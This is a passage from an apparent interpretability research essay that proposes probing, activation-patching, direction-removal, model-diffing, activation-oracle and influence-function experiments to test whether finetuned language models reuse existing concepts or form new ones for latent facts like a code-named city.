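Concept reuse explains why single added vectors work and why readability is linked to generalisation, but store and extract explains both results almost as well. Neither result shows that ordinary finetuning never builds anything new. Several further tests could narrow the choice, and researchers have already run parts of some of them, while the rest are suggestions. All need an open model, because the researcher has to read and change its activations or weights.

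### Following the model through finetuning

To learn the order in which abilities appear during finetuning, a researcher could save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few dozen steps and measure three things in each copy: accuracy on the training task, how well a probe can read the hidden city's location at the code name, and how often the model can name the city. Ye, Yao and colleagues used a similar method to follow small transformers through training on two-hop questions. The experiment proposed here would study latent facts in a pretrained language model.

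The original task's five hidden cities are too few for a probing test, because a linear probe can fit any five locations exactly, whatever the activations contain. With 100 or more code names in one finetune, researchers could compare two probes. They would train the first on the original model's activations for real city names, then apply it unchanged to the code names in the finetuned model. They would train the second on half of the code names and test it on the other half. Concept reuse predicts that the first probe will locate the code names. If finetuning has built a separate set of coordinates, only the second will.

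*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, recommends comparing each probe with a control probe of the same kind trained on random labels. Only accuracy above the control probe's counts as evidence. The checkpoint from before the first step gives a second baseline, because its activations can't contain the hidden locations. Neither control can show that the model uses the information a probe finds.

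The order of the three curves can mislead too. Suppose the error in the model's internal location starts at 6,400 kilometres and halves every 100 steps. Distance predictions improve from the start. But London is about 340 kilometres from Paris, so the model can't reliably tell the two apart until the error falls below about 170 kilometres, after roughly 520 steps. The model would seem to learn the name later than the distances, even though it had gradually learned only one thing, the location.

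A better test would compare the model's answer at each checkpoint with the city nearest to the location the probe predicts. If the model names Paris as soon as the predicted location is clearly closest to Paris, it needed no further learning to state the fact. If the predicted location is right for hundreds of steps before the model names Paris, the model probably had to learn to read its own representation, as new concept formation predicts.

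### Swapping the code name with the real city

Wang and colleagues ran part of the second test. They shifted a code name's activation to that of the real city, and the original model answered correctly. This shows that the original model can use the real city's activation, but it doesn't show that finetuning produces anything like it. A suggested way to test this is the reverse swap, which copies the activation for "City 50337" from the finetuned model into the original model and then asks the original model for the country.

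Only pretrained circuits can then produce the answer. If the original model answers "France", finetuning has represented the city in a form that those circuits can already use. Recombination and new concept formation both predict that the original model will fail, the first because it has no circuit for combining the distances, and the second because it has none for using the new representation.

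In a second swap, within the finetuned model, the researcher replaces the activation for City 50337, which stands for Paris, with the activation for the real Tokyo. If the model's answers about distances, country and food all change to Tokyo's, they depend on the same activation. If the country changes but the distances it was trained on don't, the model has stored those distances separately.

Later tokens may already have copied information from the code name, so the swap should begin in an early layer and continue through several more. Single-token code names would make the swap easier, since "50337" may take several tokens and "Tokyo" only one.

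A swap may fail simply because the new activation doesn't fit its surroundings. Barez and colleagues describe this problem for *Patchscopes*, a method that inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model describe it. The insertion can push later activations outside their normal range. Two checks would help. Replacing the code name's activation with one from another prompt about the same code name should have no effect. Replacing the activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo in the original model should change every answer. If the second check fails at some layer, we can learn little from a failure with the code name at that layer.

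The researcher could also swap only the part of the activation that the probe reads:

new activation = **h** + P(**h**ₛ − **h**)

Here **h** is the original activation, **h**ₛ is the one from the other city, and P keeps only the directions that the probe uses, so most of the activation is unchanged. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) set a demanding standard for such interventions in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They decoded a small transformer's belief about a hidden cause from its activations, changed that belief, and checked that the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. Similarly, moving City 50337's decoded location 500 kilometres east should increase the predicted distance to New York and decrease the one to Moscow, by amounts that geometry determines.

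### Removing the learned direction

Wang and colleagues tested whether adding the learned direction is enough to produce the answers. Removing it from a finetuned model would test whether the model needs it. Barez and colleagues describe the standard procedure, *amnesic probing*, which subtracts an activation's component along a direction **w**:

new activation = **h** − (**h** · **w** / |**w**|²) **w**

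Researchers could also try removing a direction in a model that has learned about a hidden city. If the model then fails both at predicting distances and at answering questions about the country, both abilities depend on that direction. This result would fit either concept reuse or new concept formation. To distinguish them, researchers could remove the same direction in prompts about the real city. The model would also do worse on questions about the real Tokyo if the code name uses its existing concept of Tokyo, but not if it formed a new one.

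The learned vectors in Gemma differed so much between runs that this last step could easily give the wrong result. For example, a vector might be the sum of a useful part, which it shares with the real Tokyo, and an orthogonal, irrelevant part three times as long. Removing the vector's direction would then delete everything that finetuning added to the code name, but only a tenth of the useful part from the real Tokyo's activation. The model would still answer questions about Tokyo well, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that finetuning had built a new concept. If the irrelevant parts are unrelated between runs, averaging the vectors from ten runs would raise the deleted share of the useful part to 53%, and reaching 90% would take 81 runs.

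Barez and colleagues also warn that a model may use a direction even if removing it doesn't change performance, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Removing almost any direction may reduce performance to some extent, so the researcher should compare the effect with that of removing random directions that carry as much variation.

### A full design for latents with and without an existing concept

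The riskiest prediction of concept reuse concerns latent facts that have no counterpart in the pretrained model. Mehri and Schütze examined this by comparing relations that differed in readability, but those relations also involved different subjects. The design suggested below keeps the subjects the same.

It uses 160 real towns in four groups of 40. In a fictional setting, each town has an animal, a colour and a metal, which depend on its group:

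| Group | Animal | Colour | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crab | Red | Silver |
| 2 | Crab | Blue | Gold |
| 3 | Zebra | Red | Gold |
| 4 | Zebra | Blue | Silver |

Neither the animal nor the colour alone predicts the metal, but together they determine it. The finetuning data never mention the groups. They give all three properties for the towns, but only the animal and colour for 80 places with code names, 20 from each group. The metal of a code-named place is therefore a latent fact.

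There are three conditions:

1. **Familiar groups.** The four groups are real regions of the world.
2. **Unfamiliar groups.** The researcher assigns the same towns to four groups at random.
3. **Taught groups.** The groups are random, but a separate round of training first teaches the model which towns belong together, for instance as members of four invented guilds.

Models in the first two conditions also go through this earlier round, but with guilds unrelated to the later groups. Before the main finetune, a probe trained on some of the towns should identify which groups the remaining towns belong to in the familiar and taught conditions, but not in the unfamiliar one. If the probe fails on the taught groups, the earlier round needs more text or more varied text.

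Because every condition uses the same towns, the experiment controls for how often each town appears in pretraining text. Mehri and Schütze could only approximate this control, using counts from one open corpus for all 11 models. Pretraining text also mentions towns from the same region together, which might help the familiar groups in some other way but would not help the taught groups.

Random groups may be harder to memorise, so each model should train until it recalls 99% of the stated facts in new wordings. The researcher should then continue training to two and four times that number of steps, since a new concept may take longer to form. To check that the inference is equally hard in every condition, the researcher can put the relevant facts in a prompt and let the original model reason in writing.

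The main outcome is the share of the 80 metals that the model gets right when the question uses a wording it has not seen. Guessing gives 50%. The researcher should also report this share separately for the code names whose animal and colour the model recalls.

Each run needs a new random grouping, new labels and a new training seed. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Guessing on 80 questions would by itself produce a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 25 points either way, which is too wide to be useful here. With 15 runs, it extends 5.5 points. Mohammadpour and Franke also used 15 seeds for each of their three conditions, although their models had only 4,051 parameters. Fifteen runs in each condition would mean 45 finetunes. A second model family would double that, but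 it is worth adding because new finetuning seeds can't show whether the result depends on one model's pretraining.

If concept reuse is the whole explanation, accuracy on the unfamiliar groups should stay at 50% however long training lasts. A reasonable standard for refuting it would be mean accuracy of at least 60% on those groups in both model families, with the confidence interval entirely above 50%. The probe must also have been at chance beforehand, and the model must have succeeded on the familiar groups. If all three conditions fail, the experiment does not test the explanation, because the model may have fitted each code name's animal and colour without placing it in a group, much as Park's model learned distances to Atlantis without learning to use its location elsewhere.

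It is better to decide in advance that a group counts as represented only if the probe can identify it before the main finetune. Otherwise, a defender of concept reuse could say that the pretrained model can already represent "crab and red" as a combination, just as it can represent a Martian pirate, and almost any success would count as concept reuse.

A model could succeed on the unfamiliar groups without having formed a new concept, by recalling the animal and colour when asked and then applying a rule that red crabs go with silver. A linear probe on the activation at the code name can help distinguish these two explanations. If the activation holds animal and colour only as two separate directions, the probe can predict the metal correctly for at most three of the four groups, or 75% of places. A higher score would mean that the model had combined the two clues before it reached the question.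 A control model that never learned any metals would show how much of this combining happens anyway.

Low-rank association makes an unusual prediction here. Write each property as +1 or −1, and let *c* be the strength with which a model fills in the correct metal for the code names. The three columns of the table are at right angles, so its nuclear norm is

√240 + √240 + √(160 + 80*c*²)

This is smallest at *c* = 0, which means no preference for either metal. The bias that Huang and colleagues analysed therefore can't fill in the missing metals by itself, though it could easily do so if the metal simply followed the animal. Success on the unfamiliar groups would also count against low-rank association as a complete explanation.

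### Three ways of finetuning on the same data

Wang and colleagues compared LoRA on one layer with LoRA on every layer, but they applied it only to the MLP blocks and didn't test full finetuning. For a complete comparison, a researcher should train both LoRA versions and a fully finetuned model on the same data. The researcher should choose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on new questions in the training format, never on questions about the latent fact, and compare checkpoints with the same training loss. Otherwise, the all-layer version's failure on places and functions could be due to poorly chosen settings.

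The comparison also needs a dataset with no latent fact to learn. Shuffling the distances among the known cities would keep the format and the range of answers, but no location would fit the shuffled distances. If single-layer LoRA trained on this dataset still moves all the activations along one line, that pattern has little to do with inferring a city.

Training on the unfamiliar groups with each method would be especially informative. If the model forms a new concept, full finetuning might succeed where single-layer LoRA fails, because a new concept may need changes in several layers. If the model learns a low-rank association, a few directions should account for most of the weight change even when the training method doesn't limit its rank.

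*Model diffing*, which compares a model before and after finetuning, could show what each method changed. Many model diffing tools use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A *crosscoder* does this for two models at once. A feature that is active only in the finetuned model looks like a new concept.

But Barez and colleagues report that these tools produce false positives. A penalty used in training can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. The tools also can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one whose direction has rotated during finetuning. If finetuning had only rotated the model's direction for Paris, a crosscoder might list it as new. The survey describes a more careful method, which continues training the original model's autoencoder in stages to separate features that come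 from the new text from those that come from the new weights. A candidate found this way is still only a hypothesis, so a researcher could also add the feature's direction to the original model. If that model can then answer questions about the hidden city, it could already use the feature, and the concept wasn't entirely new.

### Putting activations into words

A more direct approach is to have another language model describe the activation of City 50337. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models, also called *verbalisers*, in *Activation Oracles*. Each oracle is a copy of the original model, trained to answer questions about activations that the researchers insert into its prompt. Its training includes no activations from finetuned models.

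The method can recover facts learned in finetuning. The researchers finetuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time in the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a test closer to a latent fact, 20 versions of Gemma 2 had learned to give clues to a secret word that never appeared in their training data. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

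An oracle can also take as input the difference between the finetuned and original models' activations for the same prompt. In one experiment, this difference was enough for an oracle to identify that a model's finetuning had involved risky financial advice, even though the prompt was innocuous. For City 50337, the oracle would receive the difference at the code name and a question about which place it represents. An answer of "Paris" would favour concept reuse, because the oracle learned to interpret only the original model's activations.

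The oracle might also supply the answer itself. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier verbalisers on models that had learned about invented people with invented attributes. Neither verbaliser gave any correct answers. When the verbalisers had learned about the people but the model under study had not, they answered correctly in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the attribute, so the answers came from what the verbalisers had learned.

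Even with no knowledge of City 50337, an oracle could answer "Paris" because it is a likely answer to a question about a city. To check for this, the researcher should also give the oracle activations for the other code names in the same finetuned model, and for City 50337 in the original model. The prompt that produces the activations shouldn't contain any distances, because Li and colleagues found that a verbaliser could answer many questions by reconstructing the input text. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt.

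A wrong answer from the oracle isn't strong evidence that a concept is absent, either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. In Karvonen's biography test, the finetuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

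### Tracing answers to training examples

The last test asks which training examples a model's answer depends on. *Influence functions* estimate this without retraining the model for every example. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the estimated effect of removing example *i* on a measure *f*, such as the loss on an answer, as

change in *f* ≈ (1/N) **q**ᵀ H⁻¹ **g**ᵢ

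where N is the number of examples, **q** is the slope of *f* with respect to the weights, **g**ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example *i*, and H describes how the training loss curves. Ignoring the curvature leaves the similarity between slopes that Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured for reliable and unreliable sources.

The formula for influence estimates assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does in a neural network. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also point out that retraining a model with a different seed can change its behaviour as much as removing an example does, and that the estimates can miss the effect of a whole group of examples. They checked influence estimates by training models with and without the relevant data. The most influential examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain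 the fact or grammatical pattern in question. This check applies only to properties that particular examples carry, so it can't be used for a latent fact, which emerges from many examples together.

The main difficulty for City 50337 is that its training examples matter mainly as a group. If the model is trained on the city's distances to 500 known cities, removing one distance increases the uncertainty in its location by only about 0.1%, so every example would appear unimportant, although together they are the model's only evidence. Removing three quarters of the distances would only double the uncertainty, from roughly 10 to 20 kilometres. A useful experiment would therefore start with barely enough distances to identify the city.

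Dai and colleagues show how to test the influence of a group of training sentences. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small transformers and excluded sentences that contained the pattern. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained each model. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test questions lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences were also specific to their pattern, since removing them lowered accuracy on other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points.

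A researcher could apply the same procedure to latent facts by ranking the finetuning examples by their influence on the answer "France", removing the top group, retraining, and comparing the result with the removal of a random group of the same size. If the distances, name and country all depend on a shared location, removing the top group should make the answers about all three less accurate. If the model uses a lookup table, the distance to Santiago would depend mainly on the examples about Santiago. Under low-rank association, examples about other entities would matter, as Alice's city and language did for Raul.

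### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that each intervention works as intended. "Same" means the same prediction as concept reuse.

| Test | Recombination at question time | Concept reuse | Store and extract | New concept formation | Low-rank association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Neither probe finds the city at the code name | Probe from real cities improves along with the distances | Same, but perhaps only at the end of the question | Only the probe fitted to code names works; naming comes later | No clear prediction |
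| Code name's activation in the original model | No correct country | Correct country | Same, if the fact is stored at the code name | No correct country, as for recombination | No clear prediction |
| Removing the learned direction | Little effect on stored distances | Both tasks fail, and so do questions about the real city | Same | Both tasks fail, but the real city is unaffected | Both tasks fail |
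| Familiar, unfamiliar and taught groups | Similar results for all three | Success on familiar and taught groups only | Same | Success on all three, with unfamiliar groups taking longer | Chance, unless the model already represents the groups |
| Three finetuning methods | More trainable weights help, by storing more examples | One vector per code name can replace any version that generalises | Which layers can change matters most | Full finetuning does best on unfamiliar groups | A few directions dominate even in full finetuning |
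| Influence estimates | Each distance depends on its own examples | The same examples support all the answers | Same | Same | Examples about other entities also matter |

Concept reuse and new concept formation differ in every row except the last, so the first five tests could separate them. Store and extract is much harder to distinguish from concept reuse, but one further swap might help. In the finetuned model, the researcher could replace only the code name's activations, in every layer, with those from the original model. If the model still answers "Paris", the finetuned weights must retrieve the city at a later token. That result would be consistent with store and extract, but not with a version of concept reuse in which finetuning changes only the meaning of the code name.
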